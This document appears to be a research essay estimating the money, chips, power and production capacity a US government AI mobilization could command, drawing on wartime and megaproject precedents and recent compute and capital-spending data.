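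Negotiations over the fiscal 2027 defense budget give some indication of how large an increase Congress will currently accept. The Trump administration asked for $1.5 trillion, nearly 50% more than current levels, after a war with Iran had depleted weapons stockpiles. Rosenberg and Rainey report that Pentagon officials and congressional staff were working in late October on a plan closer to $1.1 trillion. The administration's request would add about 1.5% of GDP in one year. The smaller plan would add about 0.3%, which is close to the Manhattan Project's peak share. A program of that size looks politically possible without a world war, but one several times larger would need a much greater sense of emergency.

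Covid produced a sense of emergency, but much of the money Congress appropriated went to households and businesses as relief, which required no new factories.

### What the money could buy

A country that agrees to spend 1% of its GDP on chips may not be able to buy that many. The United States had unusual ways around this problem in the Second World War, and its 37.8% share depended on them. When rearmament began in 1940, about one worker in seven was unemployed, so factories could expand without taking many people from other jobs. The government later rationed gasoline, tires and meat, and in 1942 it stopped manufacturers from making civilian cars. Households saved about a quarter of their after-tax income in 1944, partly because there was so little to buy, and lent much of those savings to the government through war bonds.

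The economy of 2026 has much less slack in the industries that matter for AI. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, finds that private AI spending is already drawing resources away from other investment. Businesses in several parts of the country can't find construction workers, and investment in structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. Prices for computers and related equipment had fallen for decades, but in the third quarter of 2026 they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%. After a year at that rate, a fixed budget would buy about 12% less hardware.

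The government could also take resources from other users, as it did during the war, but a peacetime government would have trouble justifying rationing. Most of an AI project's budget would go to scarce physical goods, as the atomic bomb project's did. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge that made the nuclear material took around 80% of the money and the Los Alamos laboratory only 4%.

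Borrowing would be a problem only for the largest programs. The federal deficit was $1.99 trillion in fiscal 2026, and an AI program at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would increase it by about 6%. A program on the scale of the Second World War would be harder to finance because federal debt is already 100% of GDP. The record is 106%, reached in 1946 after the government had paid for the war. Interest rates on ten-year government bonds have also risen by about a percentage point in the past year. Baker notes that most people blame AI spending for the rise, though he is not sure they are right.

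Spending on AI could go much higher than spending on the atomic bomb because AI can be sold commercially. The government was the only customer for the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and neither brought in revenue to fund its next stage. Railway and telecom companies had paying customers, or at least expected them, and investors gave them several times as much relative to GDP. AI companies can likewise reinvest their revenue and borrow against future sales. A state project that kept its models secret and sold nothing could not raise money this way.

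### Megaproject shares as caps in AI forecasts

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report, written at Open Philanthropy, used these historical shares to help forecast when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra estimated how much compute the training would take. She assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Her main precedents for the cap were the Manhattan Project and Apollo.

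In 2020 the cap seemed to matter little in the near term. At Cotra's growth rate, the cost of the largest training run would not reach $322 billion until the early 2040s. But at the recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would rise from $1 billion in 2025 to $322 billion by about 2030. A forecaster using this method today would have to justify the cap much more carefully.

Cotra's cap is hard to compare with the historical shares, mainly because it applies to one training run, while they cover a year of an entire program. Berg and Ho assume that chips lose their value evenly over four years and that the largest run lasts 100 days, so the chips would lose about 7% of their value during the run. If the cost of a run means this loss of value, a run costing 1% of US GDP ($322 billion) would need a cluster worth about $4.7 trillion, or 15% of GDP, which approaches the spending of a war economy.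 If the cost means the price of the whole cluster, the spending would be close to the historical precedents, on the scale of a large Apollo program.

Berg and Ho avoid this confusion by using the shares as annual budgets for a whole project. Their main calculation assumes spending of 0.8% of GDP a year for three years, which they valued at $244 billion annually in 2025. The total is 2.4% of one year's GDP, more than twice the Manhattan Project's, because Berg and Ho start from the share for all of NASA and hold spending at its peak for the full three years.

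In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner uses the same history to argue that AI investment of $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, is plausible. He calls the Manhattan Project and Apollo surprisingly small, at a peak of 0.4% of GDP each, and cites the British railways and wartime borrowing as larger precedents. The railways are a good precedent for private investment, since their backers also expected to earn the money back, but they are weaker evidence for what Congress would appropriate. The wartime borrowing is relevant only if there is a comparable war.

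One percent of GDP is a reasonable limit, perhaps a little high, on what the US government would spend on AI each year in peacetime. It was too low as a limit on AI spending from all sources, since Tunguz had already put AI infrastructure spending at 1.6% of GDP before it grew in 2026.

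## From a national budget to a training run

Berg and Ho estimate that a national project starting in 2025 could train a model with 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027. That is about 500 times the compute used to train Grok 3 and nearly 10,000 times that used for GPT-4. They assume plenty of money and political support, and look mainly at physical limits. They calculate the compute twice, once from a budget and once from Nvidia's sales, and then check whether the country could power the chips.

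### From dollars to operations

The first calculation starts with spending of $244 billion a year, equal to NASA's peak share of GDP, for three years. Each row of the table multiplies the total above it.

| Step | Factor | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | – | $244 billion |
| Share spent on hardware | × 0.8 | $195 billion |
| Three years of purchases, with 1.3 times more performance per dollar each year | × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) | $779 billion at first-year prices |
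| 16-bit operations per second per dollar | × 2.2 × 10^10 | 1.7 × 10^22 per second |
| Seconds in a 100-day run | × 8.64 million | 1.5 × 10^29 |
| Utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves | × 0.4 | 5.9 × 10^28 |
| Switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers | × 2 | 1.2 × 10^29 |

An H100 can perform about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so the fourth row implies a price of about $45,000 per H100. Epoch AI puts the 2025 price of the chip alone at $26,000, and servers and networking presumably account for most of the difference. The last row doubles the total because chips can process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, major labs now widely use 8-bit numbers for training.

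The total depends more on the length of the run than on the rate of improvement in chips. Replacing the 1.3 with 1.49, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, raises the total only to 1.4 × 10^29, because the first year's purchases stay the same. A 200-day run would double the total. Epoch AI found that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

The timing is optimistic because the calculation includes chips bought through the end of 2027, while a 100-day run that ends that December has to start in September. If installation takes three months, chips bought after June would miss the run. Excluding them cuts the compute by about a fifth, to slightly under 10^29.

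### From Nvidia's sales to operations

In their second calculation, Berg and Ho estimate how many chips American buyers would own by the end of 2027 if Nvidia's sales kept growing. They value the AI hardware already in the United States in mid-2025 at $99 billion. They get this figure by multiplying Nvidia's data center revenue in 2023 and 2024 by the US share of world AI compute and writing off a quarter of each purchase per year. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia earned $47.5 billion and $115.3 billion from data centers in the fiscal years that roughly match 2023 and 2024. The $99 billion is 61% of that total, which seems reasonable after subtracting foreign sales and depreciation.

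Berg and Ho then project about $230 billion a year for new hardware. Together, the old and new chips come to around 27 million H100-equivalents, while the budget in the first calculation would buy only about 17 million.

They report that 27 million H100-equivalents could perform 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. At the same 40% utilization and 8-bit precision as before, the total is 1.8 × 10^29. Reaching 3 × 10^29 would require about 65% utilization. The error hardly affects their headline estimate of 2 × 10^29, which is close to the corrected total.

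In the first calculation, though, the government buys chips, while in the second it takes control of nearly all the chips that American companies were going to buy anyway. Berg and Ho treat the similarity between $244 billion and $230 billion as a sign that the budget is realistic. It also means that a government spending $244 billion would have been competing with private buyers for roughly the whole American supply.

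### How far ahead of the trend?

Berg and Ho put the project about two years ahead of schedule, but that lead depends on how fast training runs would have grown without it. If the largest run grows fourfold each year from GPT-4's release in March 2023, it reaches 2 × 10^29 operations in late 2029, two years after the project would. At the fivefold growth that Epoch AI now reports, it gets there in late 2028, which cuts the lead to one year. If the project's run is instead 1.2 × 10^29 operations, as in the first calculation, either lead is about four months shorter.

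Comparing chips gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that the largest training run in late 2027 could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents. A project with 27 million would have eleven times as many, which equals about a year and a half of growth at the fivefold annual rate.

### Would 7.4 gigawatts be enough?

Berg and Ho estimate that the 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 GW, compared with New York City's average of 5.7 GW. A server with eight H100s draws up to 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip, so 27 million H100s would draw up to 34 GW. The first four rows of the table show how Berg and Ho get from 34 GW to 7.4 GW, and the last three use other assumptions.

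| Assumptions | Power for 27 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| H100 servers at full load | 34 GW |
| Plus 10% for cooling and other overhead | 38 GW |
| Servers draw 40% of their maximum on average | 15 GW |
| Newer chips need half as much power (Berg and Ho's estimate) | 7.4 GW |
| Newer chips, 14% overhead, 71% average draw | 14 GW |
| Newer chips, 14% overhead, full load | 19 GW |
| Same power per H100-equivalent as OpenAI in late 2025 | 29 GW |

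The 40% is the weakest assumption. Berg and Ho use the same number for power as for computing speed, but a chip that achieves 40% of its peak speed usually draws much more than 40% of its maximum power, because it spends much of the remaining time moving data, which also takes electricity. For a typical 1 GW data center, Epoch AI assumes an average draw of 71% and an overhead of 14%. With those figures, the project needs 14 GW, nearly twice as much as under Berg and Ho's assumptions, and its power supply would have to handle peaks of up to 19 GW.

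The evidence on efficiency is mixed. Berg and Ho assume that hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies that efficiency has improved by 43% a year. But the specifications of Nvidia's chips suggest slower progress. The B300, which began shipping in 2025, draws up to 1,400 watts and does the work of about 2.5 H100s, based on figures from Epoch AI. That is around 550 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with 700 for the H100, which came out almost three years earlier. To halve the power, the project would need mostly chips newer than the B300.

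Companies' actual power use also points to a higher number. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 GW at the end of 2025 supported 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 1,100 watts each. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need over 10 GW, or about 670 watts each. That figure probably covers only the chips, and a data center typically draws about twice as much power as its chips.

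I would plan for 14 to 19 GW, and for nearly 30 GW if chips improve slowly. This weakens Berg and Ho's argument that power would not be a bottleneck. They point to 8.8 GW of new gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which is enough for 7.4 GW but not for 14. But they assume all the chips are in one place, because that is the hardest case to power. A run spread across existing data centers could use the connections that companies have already arranged.

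### The same calculation in late 2026

By late 2025, the cost of AI hardware had already fallen to about the level Berg and Ho expected for 2027. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips costs about $5.9 million, including the building and power equipment. Each chip does the work of about 2.5 H100s, so the cost is around $32,000 per H100-equivalent. Berg and Ho's assumptions imply $56,000 in 2025, falling to $33,000 in 2027.

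The cost is now about $22,000 if performance per dollar has improved by another 49% since then, but I'm not sure it has. In Epoch AI's index, the B300 has 2.3 times the H100's performance per dollar, but for 8-bit operations the ratio is only about 1.5. The index apparently also includes the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers, which may not be precise enough for much of training.

At today's GDP, NASA's peak share comes to $258 billion a year. Suppose a project spends that much from 2027 to 2029:

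- At $32,000 per H100-equivalent, with performance per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, it gets 32 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 2.2 × 10^29 operations.
- At $22,000, with a 1.49-fold improvement, it gets 55 million, enough for 3.8 × 10^29.

So the government would spend $774 billion and get slightly more compute than in Berg and Ho's estimate, but two years later, and private companies may have caught up by then. If the record for a single site, now 1.5 million H100-equivalents, keeps doubling every seven months, a company will have 32 million in one place by mid-2029 and 55 million by the end of that year.

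But private growth could easily slow down. Meta's Hyperion, the largest site in Epoch AI's forecast for January 2028, would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents, while the seven-month trend implies 6 million. At the slower pace, companies would not reach 32 million until late 2030, and the project would be about a year ahead. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) also predicts that the leading labs will slow down once they use most of the world's AI chips. Fourfold annual growth would then require AI investment, already close to $1 trillion a year, to more than double every year.

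Berg and Ho's original target is still possible in theory. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, so the total should now be around 50 million. A government that controlled just over half of these chips could start a run of nearly 2 × 10^29 operations without waiting for new factories, but it would have to pool the chips of many companies.

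### What a trillion dollars buys

$1 trillion buys about 31 million H100-equivalents at $32,000 each, or roughly 12 million Blackwell chips. A 100-day training run on them would perform 2.1 × 10^29 operations, almost exactly Berg and Ho's headline figure.

The power such a cluster needs depends on which estimate of cost per gigawatt you use. American power plants generate about 500 GW on average, and the last column assumes the cluster runs at full load.

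| Source of the estimate | Cost per GW | Power for $1 trillion | Share of US electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | $30 billion | 33 GW | 7% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | $35 billion | 29 GW | 6% |
| Foxconn, for Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips | $47 billion | 21 GW | 4% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | 17–20 GW | 3–4% |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different generations of chips and partly because they count power differently. Epoch AI estimates $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power and $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. The Foxconn estimate comes from Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

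Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster for 2030 would have 100 million H100-equivalents and draw 100 GW. His number of chips looks reasonable. It implies a cost of about $10,000 per H100-equivalent, which would require performance per dollar to improve by about a third each year from late 2025. But his power figure looks too high, because 100 GW for $1 trillion is only $10 billion per gigawatt, a third or less of any estimate in the table. Data centers have not been getting cheaper per gigawatt, even though chips have been getting cheaper per operation. A trillion dollars in 2030 will therefore probably still buy 20 or 30 GW, though each gigawatt will provide much more computing power than it does now.

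Electricity would be a small part of the cost. Wccftech reports an annual power cost of $1.3 billion per gigawatt, so powering a trillion-dollar cluster of 21 GW would cost about $28 billion a year. A government could pay several times the normal price for power with little effect on its total budget, but getting enough power quickly would be harder.

The price of chips matters much more. According to Epoch AI, buyers pay Nvidia about $17,000 per H100-equivalent for the B300, while Google pays its manufacturing partners about $5,000 per H100-equivalent for its latest chip, the TPU v7. If a government could buy chips at Google's price and everything else cost the same, $1 trillion would buy about 50 million H100-equivalents instead of 31 million. Outsiders can't get Google's price, but a buyer with a trillion dollars and legal powers over suppliers might get closer to it than a private company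 could.

A cluster of this size doesn't necessarily need public money. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected that the hardware for the largest training cluster in 2030 would cost $30 billion in a conservative scenario, $200 billion in the median one and $1 trillion in an aggressive one. The conservative scenario already looks out of date, since Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater data center to cost more than $100 billion in total.

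### What the calculation leaves out

Berg and Ho assume that the project can use every chip for one training run. But AI companies also need chips to serve their users. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. If the project took over the labs' chips and kept their products running, it would have about half as much compute for training, and the run would shrink from 2 × 10^29 operations to 10^29. The project could suspend the products for 100 days, but it would lose the revenue and cut off around a billion OpenAI users.

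Experiments also take a lot of compute. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments rather than to the final training runs of its models. The 100-day run in Berg and Ho's estimate makes this less of a problem, because the chips are free for the rest of the year. But researchers need the experiments before the run, when the project has fewer chips.

Trial runs may cause a longer delay. Developers usually test a new design at several intermediate sizes, because faults can appear at one scale that were absent at a smaller one, and each test has to finish before the next one starts. Berg and Ho acknowledge this and suggest it partly explains why GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort to train than expected. Their project would increase the largest run 500-fold in two and a half years. At fivefold annual growth, companies would take almost four years to achieve the same increase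 and would release several generations of models along the way. More money would do little to shorten this sequence of tests.

The run would also need far more data than earlier models. By a common rule of thumb, developers train a model on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) for each of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For a run of 2 × 10^29 operations, the rule gives about 40 trillion parameters and 800 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3.1, one of the largest models of 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. The project would probably have to repeat data, generate it with other models, or use much of the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and learns from its results. These methods may not work as well at this scale as fresh text has at smaller scales.

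Chip supply could also fail. Berg and Ho note that a war over Taiwan might both provoke a national project and stop Nvidia from delivering the hardware.

Even with enough chips and data, one enormous run may not be the best way to use them. Epoch AI explains that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 because additional training after the main run gave better returns. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 could perform twenty times as many operations in 100 days under Berg and Ho's assumptions. Some companies may have trained larger models without disclosing it, but they also choose to spend much of their compute on experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers. A government project with 27 million H100-equivalents would face the same choice, and might make faster progress with thousands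 of smaller experiments than with a single run of 2 × 10^29 operations.

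## How much state money would add to private spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital projects in 2026, mostly on data centers and their equipment. That is about three times the annual budget in Berg and Ho's calculation. A government that matched NASA's peak share of GDP would still supply less than half of AI investment, so the effect of its money would depend on how companies and their suppliers responded.

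### What companies already spend

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) compiled the total from what the four companies told investors in October. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84% more than a year earlier. In June, *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, put the year's spending by the biggest American technology companies at $670 billion. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter 2026) adds Oracle and gets $755 billion. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman 2026) looks at investment within the United States, whoever makes it.

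| Estimate | What it covers | Annual amount | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, June | Largest US technology companies | $670 billion | 2% |
| Fitzgerald, October | Four companies, worldwide | $720–740 billion | 2.3% |
| Wachter and Wachter, June | Five companies, worldwide | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| Furman, November | All US data centers, computers and communications equipment | $840 billion | about 2.5% |
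| Furman, November | The same, above the 2015–2022 trend | about $420 billion | 1.3% |

The company totals include some spending that has little to do with AI. Amazon spent $78.7 billion in the third quarter, but only $51.1 billion of that went to its cloud division. The totals also miss some AI spending, because companies increasingly lease data centers that others paid for (Soto, Thieu and Allen, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, 2026). Furman's $840 billion includes ordinary office computers. Subtracting the pre-boom trend removes most of these and leaves 1.3% of GDP, close to the 1.4% that Epoch AI found for the first quarter with a similar method.

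Forecasts of private spending are also rising quickly. Wall Street's forecast for AI capital spending in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). That $245 billion increase nearly equals NASA's peak share of GDP, applied to today's economy. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend $1 trillion in 2027. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1.09 trillion, or 3.4% of GDP, for the five companies they cover, although none of the companies has given a formal figure for that year. In the central case of a Brookings paper described in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), American AI infrastructure spending averages 3.63% of GDP through 2032.

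Apollo's peak share of GDP would be $130 billion today, less than Amazon's $220 billion budget for 2026. If none of it replaced private spending, it would raise the four companies' total by 18%. Epoch AI finds that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing about 70% a year, so that increase equals less than four months of growth at that rate. NASA's peak share, $258 billion, would equal about seven months.

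Those comparisons are for the whole industry. If the government gave all $130 billion to one developer, that developer would receive more than three times what Anthropic currently spends on compute in a year. An Apollo-sized budget could therefore create a clear leader among the labs, even though it would hardly change the industry's total spending.

### When a state dollar replaces a private one

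Additional spending is the part of a state program that raises total AI investment. Suppose the government gives a company $10 billion toward a data center, and the company spends $7 billion less of its own money on AI. Only $3 billion is additional. If the company had already planned to build the same data center and pays the money it saves to its shareholders, none of the $10 billion is additional.

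A state program can also displace spending by companies it doesn't fund. It can outbid them for chips, raise electricians' wages, or push up their interest rates. Economists call this crowding out, and Baker found that AI companies are already doing it to other industries. By Furman's figures, private investment outside data centers, computers and communications equipment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and factory construction fell 22% over the past year after adjusting for costs. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, reports that home building shrank at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter as data centers crowded it out.

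How much state spending speeds up AI depends heavily on whom it crowds out. If a state data center hires electricians who would have wired an office building, the country loses an office and gains compute. If it takes chips that Microsoft would have installed, total compute stays the same. State money would probably crowd out AI companies more than other industries, because chips are the largest part of the cost and AI companies are nearly the only other buyers of them.

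Most of the hardware also comes from abroad. In his simulation of the boom, Furman assumes that 75% of the extra data center spending goes to imports, including about 90% of spending on computers but only 10% of spending on construction. An American program would therefore depend heavily on how fast factories in Taiwan and South Korea could expand, which Congress can influence much less than the expansion of American factories.

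### What happens to prices

Suppose chipmakers sell 100 chips a year at $10 each, and AI companies buy all of them for $1,000. If the government then spends $500 on chips and the companies keep their budgets at $1,000, total spending rises by 50%, to $1,500. But the factories are near capacity and can raise output by only 10%, to 110 chips, so the price rises to $13.64.

The government gets 37 chips for its $500, and the companies' share falls from 100 to 73. So 27 of the chips in the new national cluster would otherwise have gone to the companies, and only 10 are extra. At the old price, those 10 would have cost $100. The other $400, or 80% of the government's money, goes to higher prices. Some of that covers the cost of running factories harder, and the rest is profit for the chipmakers.

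The result depends on the elasticity of supply, the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1%. If the elasticity is a constant *e* and buyers spend their whole budgets, then

growth in chips = (growth in spending)^(*e* / (1 + *e*))

where both growth terms are factors, such as 1.5 for a 50% increase. The example implies an elasticity of about 0.31.

| Elasticity | Price increase when spending rises 50% | Extra chips when spending rises 50% | Chips when spending rises tenfold |
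|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 36% | 10% | 1.7 times as many |
| 1 | 22% | 22% | 3.2 times as many |
| 3 | 11% | 36% | 5.6 times as many |

At the lowest elasticity, a tenfold increase in spending adds only about a quarter of an order of magnitude of compute, compared with a full order of magnitude at constant prices.

These elasticities are illustrative, but there are signs that the short-run figure is low. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI demand has raised the prices of inputs such as memory chips enough to lift headline inflation. Soto and colleagues describe high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large quantities, as a tightening constraint. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, make most of it. Chittum (2026) recounts in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that in October Microsoft cut its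 planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. Its finance chief said the company still had more demand than it could serve. Government money would not have helped Microsoft spend that $5 billion.

Supply responds much more over several years. The world's stock of AI chips has grown so fast largely because suppliers saw the orders coming and built for them. The example applies best to a sudden jump that nobody had planned for, which is the kind most mobilization scenarios describe. Higher profits would also help chipmakers expand, so the $400 isn't entirely wasted. But producing more chips would take years, and the chipmakers could keep the money instead.

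### Where public money would still matter

A government could get more for its money by encouraging suppliers to expand. A chipmaker that doubles its capacity risks being left with idle factories if the boom ends, so it may prefer to expand slowly and charge high prices. An advance purchase agreement removes some of that risk. Suppose a new memory plant needs five years of sales to pay for itself, and customers will commit to only three. The government could promise to buy the output in years four and five if nobody else does. That promise could get the plant built, and the government would spend nothing on it if demand held up.

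Private companies already commit to future purchases, which limits how much a state could add. Google alone had $924 billion of these commitments at the end of September. But companies' ability to honor them depends on how well their AI business does. A government could still pay after an AI crash, so its guarantee would be worth most to suppliers that worry about one.

Loans would add little now but perhaps a great deal later. Epoch AI finds that the big cloud companies' operating cash flow is growing 23% a year, far more slowly than their capital spending, and projected that spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, was $62 billion over the past year, down 70%, and was negative at three of them in the latest quarter. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in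 one day after its October results.

The companies have turned to outside money instead. Markus' Academy's *Data Centers* summarizes research by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, who also wrote the Brookings paper, on the companies' growing reliance on landlords, private credit and bonds backed by the data centers. Lenders have been willing so far, and Epoch AI's August case study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute. As long as companies can borrow privately, a cheap government loan mostly replaces a private one.

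In a crash, by contrast, nearly all of the state's money would add to private spending. If the four companies halved their spending, about $365 billion a year would disappear, and a program of $258 billion could replace 70% of it. Chips would be cheaper and contractors would have spare capacity. Total spending would still fall, so the program wouldn't look like a mobilization, but a state could plausibly affect the pace of AI more by preventing a slump than by adding to a boom.

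Power and the grid are a more immediate opportunity. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the finances of a 100 MW data center with a lifetime value of around $10 billion:

| Change | Cost to a US data center |
|---|---|
| One-year delay in opening | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| State tax incentives disappear | $338 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

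Companies would do better paying double for electricity than waiting a year for a grid connection. *The Compute Coalition* therefore advises governments to shorten permitting, reform the queue for grid connections, and encourage production of scarce electrical equipment, rather than subsidize an already lucrative industry. Most of these measures cost little public money, and they add capacity that companies cannot buy at any price. However, the comparison between price and delay comes from a model of a fairly small site, and faster connections will add compute only if chips are available.

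Governments can also pay for things with no commercial return, such as facilities secure enough to resist foreign spies, military systems, or safety research on models that nobody will sell. Companies underinvest in these, so government money wouldn't replace theirs. But the government would still compete with companies for chips, so a secret training run could raise total spending by its full cost without adding to the world's compute.

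### Could the government afford it?

The United States has much less fiscal room than it had before the Second World War. The government paid $963 billion in interest in the first ten months of fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *America's capital crunch*, and the table shows that amount as an annual rate. The 2026 deficit is the final figure, slightly below the $2.1 trillion that the Congressional Budget Office projected in August. The 1941 figures come from federal budget records.

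| | Fiscal 1941 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal debt held by the public | about 42% of GDP | 100% of GDP |
| Deficit | about 4% of GDP | 6.2% of GDP ($1.99 trillion) |
| Interest payments | under 1% of GDP | about 3.6% of GDP |
| Long-term government bond yields | about 2% | highest since 2007 |

The Roosevelt administration paid for the war partly by extending the income tax from the well-off to most workers. The number of taxpayers rose about tenfold, to more than 40 million, and from 1943 employers withheld the tax from wages. Taxes covered a little over 40% of federal spending from 1942 to 1945. The government borrowed most of the rest from households, banks and insurers.

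The US government borrowed cheaply because, from 1942, the Federal Reserve kept the interest rate on long-term government bonds at or below 2.5%. It did this by creating money to buy any bonds that investors wouldn't hold at that rate. Creating money this way normally causes inflation, but price controls and rationing suppressed it until 1946. When the controls ended, consumer prices rose 18% in a year, and people who had lent to the government lost much of the value of their savings.

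A cap would be harder to defend now. Inflation was 3.8% in the year to October, and *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) suggests that strong growth could give the Fed more room to raise rates. If the Fed instead bought bonds to finance an AI program, it would add to demand that is already too high.

One argument that debt rules out a spending jump is that the Treasury had to refinance $9.7 trillion of old debt this fiscal year, so higher interest rates would quickly raise the government's interest costs. Higher rates would also make borrowing more expensive for the companies the government was trying to help. Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund more than a third of the large cloud companies' AI spending by 2027. Congress will soon face other demands too, with Social Security's retirement fund due to run out in late 2032 and Medicare's hospital fund a few months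 later.

The opposing view is that governments ignore such limits in an emergency. Federal debt rose from 42% to 106% of GDP in five years because of the Second World War, and the deficit reached about 15% of GDP in 2020 despite decades of warnings about the debt. The 2020 deficit is weaker evidence for this view than it seems, because the government could then borrow for ten years at less than 1% interest.

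A rough calculation favors the second view for all but the largest programs. Suppose the government borrows 1% of GDP a year for five years, or $1.6 trillion. At 5%, the interest on that debt would be $80 billion a year. By the Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb, the extra debt would also raise interest rates by about 0.1 percentage points, which would eventually add $32 billion a year in interest on the existing debt. The two amounts together are about a tenth of what the government already pays in interest. The added interest would be unwelcome, but a government that feared losing a war would pay it.

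Tax revenue from AI-driven growth might also cover some of the cost. Wachter and Wachter infer from companies' investment plans that AI will add at least 5% to GDP by 2030. With federal revenue at about 17% of GDP, the extra output would bring in around $270 billion a year, slightly more than a budget at NASA's peak share of GDP. But in their model, interest rates also rise by half a percentage point, which would eventually add $160 billion a year to interest payments on the current debt. The revenue estimate also assumes that the companies are right about their future profits.

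If the government spent 5% or 10% of GDP a year on AI, it could not rely on borrowing alone without risking a sharp rise in interest rates. It would have to make households and other businesses spend less, through higher taxes, rationing or inflation, as it did in the 1940s.

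## Wartime production ramps and the speed of building AI compute

When chip factories are near capacity, most of a sudden rise in government spending goes into higher prices. How much compute a mobilization adds therefore depends on how fast factories can raise output. Forecasters often look to the Second World War, because American output of military aircraft rose sixteenfold between 1940 and 1944. In 2023, Tom Davidson used wartime munitions production to estimate how quickly the world could make more chips. But aircraft makers in 1940 had advantages that chipmakers lack today.

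### Aircraft, ships and rubber

| US output | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 6,028 | 19,445 | 47,675 | 85,433 | 95,272 |
| B-24 bombers, San Diego plant | 7 | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 |
| B-24 bombers, Willow Run plant | – | – | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 |
| Merchant ships, million tons of carrying capacity | under 1 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 19.2 | 16.3 |
| Main type of synthetic rubber, tons | – | almost none | 3,721 | 182,259 | 670,268 |

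The aircraft figures come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, part of the Army Air Forces' wartime statistics, and include some Canadian production that the United States financed. Aircraft output grew fastest early on, from a small base. It more than tripled in 1941 but grew only 12% in 1944. Factories delivered 255 military aircraft in January 1940 and 2,464 in December 1941, the month of Pearl Harbor.

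Later aircraft were also much bigger. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official history of the Army Air Forces, puts the increase in output at 45-fold by weight. Over the same period the industry's floor space grew perhaps 12-fold and its workforce perhaps 16-fold. The difference suggests that factories ran more shifts. Output per worker rose about 2.8-fold, as manufacturers replaced hand assembly with moving assembly lines. By the chapter's own figures, hiring contributed far more than new techniques did, although the chapter concludes that the techniques mattered most.

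Converting existing factories helped mainly with aircraft parts. Subcontractors made about 30% of airframe weight, and many of them had worked for the car industry. They were reluctant to switch while they could still sell to civilian customers, but became willing when the government cut car production. Managers were also scarce, and the time companies needed to build up their management was one of the main limits on growth. The five leading airframe companies grew from an average of 3,500 employees each at the end of 1938 to over 100,000 each five years later.

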